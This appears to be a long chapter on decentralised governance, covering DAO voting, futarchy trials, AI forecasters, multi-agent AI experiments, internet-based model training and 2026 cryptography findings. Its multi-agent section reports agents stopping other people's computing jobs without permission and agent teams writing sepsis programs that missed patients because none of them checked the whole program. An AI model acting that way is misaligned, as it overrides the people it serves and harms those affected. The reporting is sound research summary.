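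To prevent such purchases, 15 of the 48 DAOs require voters to lock up their tokens, and none of these has suffered an attack of this type. Locks make a large holder share the consequences of its votes, but they also stop small holders from leaving. At Curve, a token exchange, holders must lock their tokens for four years to get full voting power. Many avoid being locked in by giving their tokens to an intermediary, Convex, which locks them, casts the votes and issues a tradable substitute. Convex has 53% of the votes at Curve, and a similar service, Aura, has 65% at Balancer, another exchange. Customers who dislike how Convex votes can sell the substitute, often at a large discount, but this doesn't reduce Convex's power because it keeps the original tokens and their votes.

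A fork is a stronger threat when the minority can take everything valuable with it. The supporters of Ethereum Classic could do this, and so could the creators of Bitcoin Cash, who split from Bitcoin after a dispute over its rules. Members of a DAO can copy its code just as easily, but the treasury stays in the original contract unless the rules let departing members take a share. Mining pools are probably the easiest to leave, because members own their machines and can connect them to another pool. Foundry is therefore much more constrained than one would expect from its 30% share, as long as the other pool is really independent of it.

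Some evidence suggests that large holders hold back from using their power. Fritsch and colleagues found that one Compound delegate could have changed the result of five of the nine proposals it voted on, yet large delegates as a group disagreed with small ones on only 6 of 84. At Uniswap, the two groups disagreed on one proposal out of ten, and that vote was close. Fear of an exodus may explain this, but the proposals may also have been uncontroversial, or people may have settled their objections before the vote. The small delegates may also have followed the large ones, since participants in some DAOs have told interviewers that they vote with influential members to protect their reputations.

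## Experiments with betting markets and with groups of AI agents

Token voting gives rich people more influence, and futarchy might do the same, though Hanson expected speculators to correct prices that someone had pushed the wrong way. Economists have tested whether speculators do this since the 2000s, and blockchain projects have recently begun to use markets to make real decisions. The other early hope, that many interacting programs would form a better system together, became much easier to test once language models could work as agents.

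### Can money move the price?

Hanson, Oprea and Porter (2006), in *Information Aggregation and Manipulation in an Experimental Market*, had volunteers trade an asset that would turn out to be worth 0, 40 or 100. Each trader was told one value the asset would not have, so the group knew the answer although no individual did. In some sessions, half the traders earned a bonus if the price was high. They bid too much, as expected, but prices were on average no less accurate, because the other traders adjusted the prices at which they were willing to trade.

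Such an adjustment is easier when everyone knows which way the manipulators are pushing the price. Oprea, Porter and colleagues (2008), in *Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?*, added outsiders who had to estimate the asset's value from the price alone. Some traders were paid according to what the outsiders believed. These traders tried to mislead the outsiders, but the outsiders' estimates got no worse.

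In a later, less reassuring study, *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) placed random bets in 817 existing markets and recorded the prices every hour. Their effects on prices faded somewhat but were still visible after 60 days. Markets with more traders, more trading or an outside source of probabilities were harder to move. In futarchy, a manipulator needs the effect to last only until the decision, which may be just days away.

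*Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets* (Choo, Kaplan and Zultan, 2021) reports an experiment in which managers who suspected manipulation made too little use of the market's information and chose worse policies, even when there was no manipulation. Futarchy avoids part of this problem because the market price determines the policy automatically, but citizens who distrust the prices may not accept the resulting laws for long.

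### Optimism's grants contest

Optimism, a blockchain network built on Ethereum, tried a version of futarchy in the spring of 2025. A market and the network's Grants Council each chose five projects from the same list of 22 to receive 100,000 of Optimism's tokens. The grants were meant to increase "total value locked", the money that people have deposited in projects on Optimism and its sister blockchains. Forecasters used play money to trade on how much each project's deposits would grow over 84 days if it received a grant, and the five projects with the highest forecasts became the market's choices.

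According to Optimism's *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings*, 430 forecasters took part after the organisers removed 4,122 suspected bots. About nine in ten sign-ups were probably fake, which is unsurprising because every new account came with free play money. Of the 430 forecasters, 88.6% had never taken part in Optimism's governance before. The open market drew in more people than a closed committee would have, as Optimism had hoped when it announced the trial.

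Deposits in the market's five projects grew by about $32.5 million more than deposits in the Council's first five choices. The two lists shared two projects, so the difference comes from the other three on each list, and mostly from Balancer & Beets, which the market chose and the Council ranked sixth, one point short of its first five. The market picked the two best performers but also the worst. Both lists included Rocket Pool, which the market ranked first and which ended with no deposits that counted towards the measure.

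The forecasts were far too high. Those for the market's five winners add up to about $239 million, whereas a commenter on Optimism's forum put the actual growth at about $31 million. The top ten forecasts all lay between $37 million and $59 million, so a small distortion could change the result, although a market can still choose well if its forecasts are all inflated equally. Polynomial and Silo, in fifth and sixth place, both had forecasts of $41.2 million, but Polynomial won the market's last grant and Silo had to get its money from the Council.

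Optimism blames the play money, since forecasters lost nothing by exaggerating and projects had a reason to push up their own forecasts. The question was also incomplete, because it covered how a project would do with a grant but not how it would do without one. A project that would grow by $50 million anyway would rank above one that a grant could raise from nothing to $20 million. Optimism's *S7 Grants Council Impact Analysis* later tried to estimate the grants' effect by comparing projects just above and just below the cut-off, but with 22 projects this was unlikely to give a clear answer.

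The Council may also have been a weak benchmark. A commenter who took part in its vote complained that members saw little more than names on a spreadsheet, and suggested that picking projects at random would be a better comparison. An organiser replied that the Council had been free to collect full applications, as it usually did. Either way, the trial is decent evidence that a crowd of newcomers can choose about as well as a poorly informed committee, but it provides little evidence about whether a market would beat a well-informed one.

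### MetaDAO's record

MetaDAO, which opened on the Solana blockchain in November 2023, runs real-money decision markets for itself and other DAOs. It measures success by the price of the DAO's token instead of Hanson's index of national welfare. According to Bankless' *The beauty of futarchy*, people trade the token in a "pass" market and a "fail" market for some days or weeks, and the proposal passes if the average price is at least 3% higher in the "pass" market.

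This measure gives a quick result and needs no officials to calculate it. It should also protect small holders better than token voting does. Someone who proposes to pay himself the whole treasury, as an attacker did at Synthetify, must keep the "pass" price up while traders who have read the proposal are selling. In a thinly traded market, that might still cost less than the treasury is worth. Since late 2025, MetaDAO has therefore moved part of the money that supports a token's ordinary trading into its decision markets, as Pine Analytics' *MetaDAO Q4 2025 Quarterly Report* describes. However, the markets can only favour what investors will pay for. This is a narrow goal even for a company, and it would be a bad one for governing a country.

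The markets sometimes overrule the people in charge. Bankless reports that one market approved the destruction of some of MetaDAO's tokens against its team's wishes, and that another closed an investment fund, mtnCapital, and returned the money to its holders. The markets have also set the founders' pay, which Blockworks' *MetaDAO Token Transparency Filing* gives as $90,000 a year each, plus 2% of all tokens for every $1 billion increase in MetaDAO's market value, up to 10%. Under another approved proposal, MetaDAO hired Hanson as an adviser for 0.1% of the tokens, so he now has a financial interest in the project's success.

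The use of decision markets has grown from a low base. An early survey by Coinlive counted 62 markets at nine DAOs. In October 2026, *Conditional Markets Are Beginning to Blossom*, by the cryptocurrency investor Galaxy, reported that decision markets, including those outside MetaDAO, governed $50.5 million at 22 DAOs, an average of $2.3 million each. Some of the better-known clients also keep ordinary token voting. One of the founders admitted in Blockworks' *Futarchy needs ‘one great success’ to become Solana’s go-to governance model* that he had not foreseen how hard people would find it to learn the system.

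None of this shows that the markets decided well, because nobody knows what would have followed the opposite decisions, and MetaDAO had no committee choosing from the same list for comparison. In *My Best Idea* (Overcoming Bias, 2026), written thirty years after he first proposed decision markets, Hanson says few organisations have been willing to try them because organisational decisions are usually so political. The DAOs that volunteer are presumably less political than most, or at least keener on markets.

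### When the traders are machines

The best AI forecasters are now about as good as professionals. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on the forecasting site Metaculus. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, well within the range of chance (p = 0.935). A year earlier they had led by 20 points. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reaches a similar conclusion using different questions.

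This helps futarchy where it seemed weakest, on obscure regulations that few human traders would study, because a bot can study a thousand of them cheaply. However, futarchy needs conditional forecasts, such as what will happen to crime if the city adopts a policy. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that in a test about a year earlier, AI did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. The experts consulted for the article thought that AI was improving but still behind the best people.

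A large number of bots is not enough. Wilson found that a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points, far more than the ten best did. A market corrects for this to some extent, because bad traders run out of money. It corrects less well for errors that the good traders share. If each of *n* forecasts has an error with variance σ<sup>2</sup>, and any two errors have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average forecast's error is

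σ<sup>2</sup>(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*).

If the correlation between any two forecasters' errors is ρ = 0.5, averaging ten forecasts reduces the error variance from σ<sup>2</sup> to 0.55σ<sup>2</sup>, and averaging a thousand reduces it only to about 0.50σ<sup>2</sup>. Bots built on the same few language models may well have errors this strongly correlated.

Bots may also copy the market they are supposed to inform. ForecastBench shows forecasters the current market price for some of its questions. *The copier line* reports that 442 of its 527 forecasters did worse than this price and that none demonstrably did better. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that an AI tied to market prices will move whenever the market moves, even without real news. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, but the objection is sound. A bot that repeats the price scores well in a test but adds no information to a market.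 If most traders did this, the price would depend on the few who still looked at the evidence.

A good forecaster does not always bet sensibly, either. Stair AI (2026), a company that sells tools for auditing agents, let 56 agents bet on the football World Cup. In 24% of bets, the agent went against the outcome that its own reasoning most supported, and 68% of the agents would have ended up with more money if they had sized their bets to fit their stated probabilities. Better software can probably fix these errors.

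The best reason for a government with an excellent AI forecaster to use a betting market as well is that it would otherwise have to choose one forecaster and trust the company behind it. A market lets rival forecasters compete and pays people to reveal what only they know. A market has this advantage only if the rivals are independent.

### Teams with a common task

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model that behaves responsibly alone also does so in a team. They used five of Anthropic's Claude models: Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview. In the basic comparison, either one agent wrote a program alone or a manager agent divided the job among eight programmer agents, all running on the same model. The programmers could not message each other. The researchers ran each model about 30 times in each arrangement.

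One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, and a missed case was fatal. Under the instructions, the program had to catch at least 95% of cases and spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could do both, so the agents had to decide which goal to sacrifice. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. Catching the required 27 would cost at least $1,445 per patient, while a budget of $1,000 per patient would pay for only 14 treatments, enough for half the cases at best.

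Teams sacrificed patients more often than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the models, a team's program caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than a single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. The other programming task was to recommend 50 news articles from a set in which the popular ones were mostly misinformation. On this task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models ranged from 12 to 17. A test of a single agent therefore gives little idea of how a team of the same agents will behave.

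The table shows how many points various arrangements gained over the basic team, averaged over the five models.

| Arrangement | Sepsis cases caught | Recommendations free of misinformation |
|---|---|---|
| One agent alone | +24.1 | +12.4 |
| Team with a group chat | +12.5 | +4.3 |
| Team with a safety lead | +26.4 | +1.5 |
| Team with a written safety specification | +15.2 | +5.3 |
| Team with both lead and specification | +31.8 | +8.5 |

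The safety lead was one of the eight programmers, responsible for the safety of the whole program and allowed to change anyone's code. The manager wrote the specification before dividing up the work. Several other arrangements did not reliably help, including having the agents review one another's work, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for the whole program's safety did not work either, and an agent took on the job only when it was the one named to do it.

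Srinivasan and colleagues attribute the gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of bystanders to leave a problem to somebody else. They had another Claude model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the complete sepsis program, noticed that it missed patients, and tried to fix it. Teams did all three less often than the single agent. Once the analysis allowed for these differences, the single agent's lead shrank from 24 points to 4. The experimenters did not assign these behaviours at random, so the result does not prove that the behaviours caused the gap, but the success of the safety lead supports the explanation. The explanation is much weaker for the news task, where the same adjustment reduced the lead only from 12.4 points to 10.4.

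A consulting task gave a similar result for Opus 4.1. Another Claude model rated proposals from teams of eleven or twelve agents as less ethical than those from a single agent, but when the team had an independent ethics lead, its proposals were rated higher than the single agent's. For most other models, the gap between teams without an ethics lead and single agents was smaller.

The sepsis score measures caution rather than good judgement, since a program that treated every patient would get full marks, so it does not show that the teams were always worse doctors. But the agents mostly did not weigh the trade-offs and decide to accept more deaths. Often none of them knew that the program would lead to more deaths, because none had run the finished version on real data.

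These teams were at most weakly decentralised, since they had one owner, one manager and a common goal, but dividing the work was enough to cause the problem. The solution was to give one agent authority over the others' work. The owner of a team can do this immediately, but in a network of independently owned programs, such as Goertzel's MindSites, all the owners would first have to agree.

### One agent for each person, or one for all

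Ownership is more dispersed in *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026), which studied people who share a resource and want different things from it. In the main comparison, either one "coordinator" agent served everybody or each person had their own agent, and these agents could message each other. The study used up to five models (Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, two versions of GPT-5.6, and Qwen3.8-max) and 77 scenarios in four settings, usually with 20 runs of each.

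- *Computing budget.* Between 4 and 16 researchers share a night's allowance of AI computing. In one scenario, four researchers have jobs that need 288 million units, and the allowance is 100 million.
- *Software release.* Four programmers want their corrections included before a deadline, but there is time to test only some of them.
- *Clinic.* Urgent patients call a clinic that has no free appointments, so each booking means moving somebody else's.
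- *Group orders.* Friends share a food order or a holiday booking, and one of them has a special request.

Separate agents did worse overall in all four. For the two Claude models, the results in the first three settings were as follows.

| Setting and measure | Opus 5: coordinator | Opus 5: separate agents | Sonnet 5: coordinator | Sonnet 5: separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget, % of best possible value | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
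| Software release, % of best possible value | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |
| Clinic, % of urgent patients handled properly | 84 | 71 | 74 | 65 |

In the group orders, the coordinator honoured the special request about twice as often.

The failures had different causes. With the computing budget, many agents did nothing, and the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10% as teams grew from four to sixteen. The GPT and Qwen agents instead intervened too much, stopping or cutting back other people's jobs without permission 3.9 to 7.1 times per run. These interventions usually went along with a higher score for the group, though they could harm the people whose jobs were stopped.

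In the group orders, the agent that placed the order had nearly always received the special request, but in a third to a half of cases it had not read it in time. Blocking the checkout until the agent had read its messages turned 73% of Opus 5's failed runs into successes, compared with 46% when the experimenters reran them unchanged. Putting one agent in charge of the checkout made almost no difference.

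The clinic experiment bears on the old dispute over whether a global brain would be sane. Goertzel thought this depended on how well its parts understood each other. In the scenarios where a patient's details arrived over several calls, at least one agent eventually had all the facts in 80% of the cases that Opus 5 missed, but the patient still did not get the appointment. Opus 5 agents that had only the clinic's shared notes and calendar did better than agents that could also message each other, by 81% to 70% in the runs that allow a comparison.

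Some remedies needed no central control. In the computing setting, a lead agent that could only give advice improved the result at every team size. When it was told to put the most valuable jobs first, it beat the coordinator in groups of four and eight. In the software setting, Opus 5 agents that all knew the release manager's order of priority did about as well without a lead as with one. In the clinic, three shared instructions raised the success rate of separate Opus 5 agents from 71% to 95%, compared with 84% for the coordinator. A good shared rule can replace a leader, much as Turchin's theory allows. But in each case the experimenters wrote the rule, knowing what had gone wrong.

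### Where many agents did better

Groups of agents can also catch mistakes. A Russian news report, *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026), describes an experiment in which nearly 1,000 agents from 35 laboratories spent twelve weeks doing research. They produced 936 studies and started a journal with AI editors and reviewers. By rerunning the code on the original data, the reviewers found errors that nobody could have seen by reading the manuscript. Some agents publicly withdrew their own claims.

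Two AI judges, who did not know which papers the agents had written, gave the agents' work 9.0 out of 10 for experimental rigour and recent human papers 7.0. The human papers scored slightly higher for originality and importance. AI judges may prefer the way AI writes, and the group was not compared with a single agent on the same budget. People also chose the general topics. Still, the group was much larger than any in the controlled experiments, and the agents' owners were spread across many institutions.

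One likely reason review worked here but not in the programming teams is that each reviewer had a complete study to judge and no task other than finding its faults. In the programming teams, the work was divided into pieces, and nobody was responsible for faults that appeared only when the pieces were combined. The journal's reviewers were thus in a position somewhat like the safety lead's.

Other research is similarly divided. Paliskara and colleagues cite a study by Shen and colleagues in which simulated firms staffed by teams of agents were more effective than single agents but less aligned with ethical goals. They also note that a large group of agents produced OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, a famous problem about the flow of fluids. But they also cite tests of 260 configurations in which coordination made agents less accurate at step-by-step tasks.

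Variety within the group seems to matter too. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) tested groups of nine agents that had the same information and chose between shared resources. Groups made up of copies of GPT-5.6 Sol completed 6.0 jobs on average. Giving all nine agents the same number to read lowered this to 5.1, while giving each a different number raised it to 7.3, although the overall demand for each resource hardly changed. Identical agents tend to make the same choice at the same time, and even a meaningless difference between them can lead them to choose differently. Different numbers also helped groups of Gemini agents, but not groups of Claude Haiku agents, which all chose the same resource whatever they read.

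### From nine agents to a worldwide network

The controlled experiments used teams of 4 to 52 agents, while a worldwide network might have millions. Participation fell sharply as teams grew from 4 to 16 agents, but this trend cannot be extrapolated to a million. Large groups of people develop institutions that small groups do not need, and the research agents with their journal began to do the same. Cost is one reason larger trials are rare. Running 74 of Paliskara and colleagues' scenarios once, with separate Opus 5 agents, means processing about 3.4 billion tokens.

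The experiments also left out some difficulties that agents would face on the internet. Srinivasan and colleagues' agents all had the same goal, and none of the teams had to deal with an intruder or with one owner posing as fifty. However, the experimenters deliberately wrote tasks in which goals clash, so the size of the gaps shows how badly a team can handle a conflict, not how often conflicts will arise.

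The most important difference is that these agents had no money or reputation to lose. Sharing a computing budget is almost exactly the problem that Miller and Drexler proposed auctions to solve. The poor results support their account of the problem but don't show whether auctions would solve it. Testing that would require giving the same sixteen researchers the same jobs and allocating the computing budget by auction.

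## Technical trials: training AI on scattered computers and keeping ledgers secure

Most of the agents in these experiments ran on models that a few companies had trained in their own data centres. In 1996 Goertzel hoped that the web's ordinary computers could support a mind, but by 2001 his plan for Webworld gave them only the slow jobs. Since 2023 several groups have tried to train large language models, a much harder job, on computers connected only by the internet.

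### Why training needs constant exchange

Training a language model means adjusting billions of numbers, called parameters, until the model predicts text well. In the simplest arrangement, each chip holds a copy of the model, reads its own batch of text and calculates how much to change each parameter and in which direction. This set of changes is called a gradient. The chips average their gradients, make the same change to every copy and start on the next batch. According to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, the chips need to update each other several times a second. Unlike a SETI@home work unit, each step depends on every chip's results from the step before.

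A home connection is far too slow for this. Ten billion parameters at 16 bits each make 20 gigabytes, which take about 27 minutes to send at 100 megabits a second. If the calculation for one step takes ten seconds, the computer spends over 99% of its time sending. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a model like DeepSeek v3, with 671 billion parameters, would take about 5,000 years at a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits a second.

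### Working alone for hundreds of steps

The usual solution comes from Google DeepMind, where Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, let each site train by itself for long periods:

1. All *R* sites start with the same parameters, θ.
2. Each site trains its copy on its own text for a fixed number of "inner" steps, without contacting the others. Site *r* ends with parameters θ<sub>*r*</sub>.
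3. Each site sends the difference between its start and its finish, Δ<sub>*r*</sub> = θ − θ<sub>*r*</sub>.
4. The sites average the differences and apply the result to the shared model in an "outer" step, after which the new parameters are θ − α × (Σ Δ<sub>*r*</sub>)/*R*. The number α sets the size of the step.

Suppose that one parameter starts at 1.00 and that three sites end with 1.10, 1.06 and 0.96. The differences are −0.10, −0.06 and 0.04, which average −0.04, so the new value is 1.04 if α is 1. DiLoCo also uses momentum, which carries part of earlier changes into the next one.

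If a site runs 500 ten-second steps between exchanges, it computes for 5,000 seconds and sends for 1,600, so sending takes 24% of the time. If the site compresses the data to a quarter of its size, sending takes 400 seconds, or about 7% of the time.

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) compresses the differences much further. It divides them into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sends only the 64 largest from each block, using 2 bits for each value and 12 for its position. This reduces each block from 131,072 bits to 896, a factor of 146. Each site keeps a record of what it has not sent and adds 95% of it to the next difference, so a small change that keeps pointing in the same direction is eventually sent. A site can also send some parameters while it trains the others, as in *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025). Epoch AI estimates that method's total saving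 at a factor of 100.

Douillard and colleagues found that training with DiLoCo across eight sites worked as well as ordinary training while communicating 500 times less. Later results are less favourable. Epoch AI estimates, using measurements from *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025), that going from one site to eight reduces quality as much as losing a third of the computing power. If that trend continued, 10,000 sites would need six times as much computing power as a single data centre for the same result. This extrapolates a long way from eight sites, but it suggests that DiLoCo suits a few dozen well-equipped participants better than a million households.

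DiLoCo also requires every site to hold a complete model, which a home computer often can't. Pluralis Research, a company that develops training over the internet, therefore splits the model between computers. In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) divided a model into seven consecutive stages. Each computer holds one stage, processes what it receives, compresses the result to about a hundredth of its normal size and passes it to a computer with the next stage. Computers that hold the same stage occasionally average a small fraction of their parameters while they continue to train.

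### The largest runs

The table compares three models trained over the internet with two trained in data centres. It gives the amount of text in word pieces (words or parts of words) and the amount of computing in FLOP (single arithmetic operations), using the usual estimate of six FLOP per parameter for each word piece. Lidin and colleagues tested all five models on MMLU, a set of exam questions with four possible answers each, so guessing scores 25%.

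| Model and developer | Where it was trained | Parameters | Word pieces | Computing | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1, Prime Intellect | Internet | 10 billion | 1.0 trillion | 6 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 32.7% |
| Consilience, Nous Research | Internet | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 24.2% |
| Covenant-72B, Covenant AI | Internet | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 5 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 67.1% |
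| K2, LLM360 | Data centre | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 65.5% |
| LLaMA-2-70B, Meta | Data centre | 70 billion | 2.0 trillion | 8 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 65.6% |

Covenant AI organised its run on Bittensor and published the finished model in March 2026. The model did slightly better on this test than K2, which used about 15% more computing power, though it did worse on some others. Training on scattered computers doesn't have to ruin a model. The comparison is not controlled, since the five models learned from different texts. Consilience's score is no better than guessing, but Lidin and colleagues tested an early version from an unfinished project.

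Each participant had at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, which are made for data centres, not households. On average 17 participants contributed at a time, and at least 70 contributed at some point in the run. They alternated 20 minutes of computing with 70 seconds for the exchange, so the chips were busy 94.5% of the time. For INTELLECT-1, a much smaller model, the figure was 82%.

Meta's LLaMA-2 dates from 2023, and newer models are far better. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the test, the chat version of Covenant-72B scored 40.9%. The Decoder's *Arcee AI spent half its venture capital* gives 89.1% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, a leading model from around the same time. The test settings differed, but that is unlikely to explain the 48-point gap. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in *ImportAI 449* (2026) that people would have been pleased with Covenant-72B in 2023 or 2024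 but might find it old-fashioned in 2026.

Covenant AI then left its part of Bittensor, Subnet 3. Its successor there announced plans to train a trillion-parameter model, according to TAO Daily's *Teutonic Is Live*. The model that appeared in August 2026 has 8.6 billion parameters. It came from a contest in which participants separately tried to improve the current best version, and a challenger replaced that version only if it clearly predicted text better. According to the model card, dendriteholdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*, 203 of 2,163 challenges succeeded in 70 days. The contest avoids the problem of slow connections because participants exchange only finished versions, but it discards the work put into losing versions.

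Teutonic-I has about an eighth as many parameters as Covenant-72B but scored higher on MMLU, at 75.3%. Its model card does not identify the training data or indicate whether anyone checked them for the test questions. On GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, it scored 34%, where guessing gives 25%. Months earlier, Claude Opus 4.6 had scored 89% on a subset of those questions.

Pluralis-8B is the run most like what Goertzel pictured in 1996. Avraham and colleagues trained it in 40 days with 330 contributed computers. Most had consumer graphics cards, and their owners joined 669 times and left 607 times during the run. Per unit of computing power, the network processed text at 63% of the rate of a data centre with Nvidia H100 chips, and the model learned nearly as well as one trained centrally. This is good evidence that scattered home equipment can train a real model, but the training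 used only about 3 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, less than INTELLECT-1 had used.

0G Labs (2026), a blockchain company, claims that in July 2025 it trained a model with 107 billion parameters, more than in any of these runs, using methods it developed with China Mobile. Parameter count alone is a poor measure of a training run, because a developer can build a huge model and train it only briefly. The company has begun retraining the model in public and promises to release the weights and test results, which would allow a proper comparison.

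Some later stages of training suit scattered computers better. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the better ones more likely. The attempts can come from a copy of the model that is a few updates old, so slow connections do less harm. Each computer can also work on its own attempts, which makes the job closer to SETI@home's. For INTELLECT-2, Prime Intellect used more than 800 computers in this way to improve an existing model with 32 billion parameters, but it trained the larger INTELLECT-3 in a centralised setting.

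### Who controlled the runs

These projects distributed the computing more widely than the decision-making. Anyone with suitable equipment could offer work to Covenant-72B, but a validator chose whose work to include. It measured how much each participant's proposed change improved the model's predictions, both on the text assigned to that participant and on other text. A change that helped more on the other text earned a negative score, because the participant had probably copied it. SETI@home could check an answer by having two computers do the same calculation, but Covenant-72B's validator had to estimate how useful each contribution was. Covenant AI chose the training text, and its team adjusted the training schedule during the run. It later published the weights, so anyone can keep and change a copy.

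A single Pluralis server admitted computers to the training run, assigned each to a stage of the model and could exclude one by refusing to renew its credential. Avraham and colleagues say that no single party possesses the full weights, which is meant to keep the model's value among the people who trained it. But Pluralis' services saved the state of the run, so the company could presumably have assembled a complete copy. The contributors could not, and one stage of a model is unusable without the others, so they had less power to act on their own than a person who downloads Covenant-72B.

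### How far scattered training can scale

At the end of 2025, Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends, estimated that the largest training runs over the internet had used about a thousandth of the computing used to train leading models such as xAI's Grok 4. The computing used in internet runs had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for leading models. If both trends continued, the internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years.

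Epoch AI does not expect the trend to last that long, because the groups would have to find enough computers. It used two earlier networks as guides. At its peak, Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, could have performed 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in 100 days, about as much as GPT-4's training required. Bitcoin's mining equipment and buildings are worth about $30 billion, which would pay for a data centre able to train a model with 3 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, more than any model had used by 2025. Epoch AI concludes that today's networks could grow between 30 and 3,000 times larger but are unlikely to reach the frontier this decade.

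The upper figure depends on paying participants. Bitcoin's machines can't train a language model, so they are evidence only of how much people will invest when a network pays them. An AI network would also have to pay, and its token would need buyers who wanted the AI or expected the price to rise. With volunteers alone, the total would be closer to the lower figure.

Evidence from 2026 is also a reason for caution. If the largest decentralised run had kept growing twentyfold a year, it would have gone from about 6 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP to about 10<sup>25</sup>. Covenant-72B used 5 × 10<sup>23</sup>, and neither Pluralis-8B nor the Teutonic contest produced a bigger model. Growth seems to have slowed, although a larger, unpublished run may be under way. If leading models kept growing fivefold a year, the gap between them and decentralised models has widened.

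Cost is probably a bigger obstacle to training over the internet than slow connections, which took up only about 5% of Covenant-72B's time. Epoch AI expects internet training to remain limited to smaller groups, because a company with billions to spend can build a data centre, which is more efficient. Even a small company may prefer to rent chips in one place. Arcee AI, an American start-up, used 2,048 such chips for 33 days, at a cost of about $20 million, to train an open-weight model. The model scored 83.4% on MMLU-Pro, more than twice Covenant-72B's score.

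### Training a model and running a copy

Running an open-weight model is a much smaller task than training one. A person downloads the finished parameters once, which takes the same 27 minutes for the 10-billion-parameter example, and can then use the model without contacting anybody. They can also adjust it with a modest amount of extra training.

Most of the capable models that people run in this way came from data centres. The Decoder describes the open-weight field as dominated by Chinese laboratories such as Qwen, MiniMax and Zhipu. Companies that publish their weights have therefore done far more to spread ownership of AI than training over the internet has. If these companies all stopped publishing, groups like Covenant AI would matter more, because they could still produce new models, though much weaker ones.

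### Rules that rely on large data centres

Scattered training could weaken rules that rely on monitoring large data centres, and *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes two ways this could happen. In one, a big company spreads a training run over several of its own sites. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* finds that a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart is feasible, although companies will probably build bigger single sites first. A regulator would have more buildings to inspect but could still hold one owner responsible.

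The other is training by a community over the internet, where there may be no single owner. Epoch AI concludes that such projects limit what can be regulated through large data centres. Rules that work through data centres still cover the most powerful new models, because nobody has come close to training one over the internet. They are less dependable for models small enough for internet groups to train, and these groups will be able to train larger models if they grow or training becomes more efficient. Rules about training also do little to control copies of models that are already public.

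The runs described here are limited evidence on this question because all of them were public and had known organisers. Several were centred on a company that a government could have approached in the way Lessig described. The implications for safety policy depend on whether open access does more good than harm.

### The cryptography findings of December 2026

Covenant AI's participants received their pay through Bittensor's ledger, and any such ledger depends on signatures that nobody can forge. On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic jointly announced that tests of their unreleased AI models had turned up flaws in some of the cryptographic methods on which internet security relies. Each company had made its discovery independently. The flaws lie in the mathematics of these methods, so they have always existed.

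The companies named no algorithms and did not disclose their methods. They said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the "post-quantum" standards of the US institute NIST. Those standards use different mathematics and are meant to withstand quantum computers, which could in theory break many current cryptographic methods. The US National Security Agency had already told the owners of national security systems on 2 December to move to the standards faster.

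Outsiders therefore don't know whether any blockchain uses the affected methods, and the announcement is not evidence that Bitcoin or Ethereum is broken. Traders were still worried, and The Block's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their AI models found weaknesses in internet cryptography* (2026) reported that Bitcoin was at about $43,560 on the day of the statement, down 9.8% in 24 hours.

Bitcoin's signatures currently use elliptic-curve cryptography. Anyone who could calculate a private key from its public key could sign a payment from the owner's account, and every computer on the network would accept it as genuine. Even a miner with most of the network's computing power can't forge a signature now. Votes in a DAO also depend on signatures, so a forger could take over an organisation, including one that controls an AI.

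Many coins have some protection because a typical Bitcoin address contains only a hash of the public key, and the key itself stays hidden until the owner spends from that address. Nakamoto's advice to use a new key for every payment therefore also keeps the public keys for unspent coins hidden, but many owners ignored it. A census described in *Nine Bitcoin developers make post-quantum signatures a priority* found that 35.6% of all bitcoin, about 7.2 million coins, was held where the key or an equivalent script was already public. Presidio Bitcoin (2026) had earlier estimated about 6.5 million, and attributed over two thirds of them to reused addresses.

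### Why a network changes its cryptography slowly

OpenAI and Anthropic say they have brought forward the move of their own systems from "several years out" to the first half of 2027. Their managers can order such a change, but nobody can order it for Bitcoin, where it requires several groups to act:

1. Developers agree on a new signature scheme and write the software.
2. Enough miners and other participants install it. If they disagree, the network may fork.
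3. Wallet makers and exchanges add support for the new signatures.
4. Every owner moves their own coins to a new type of address, because nobody else has the keys.

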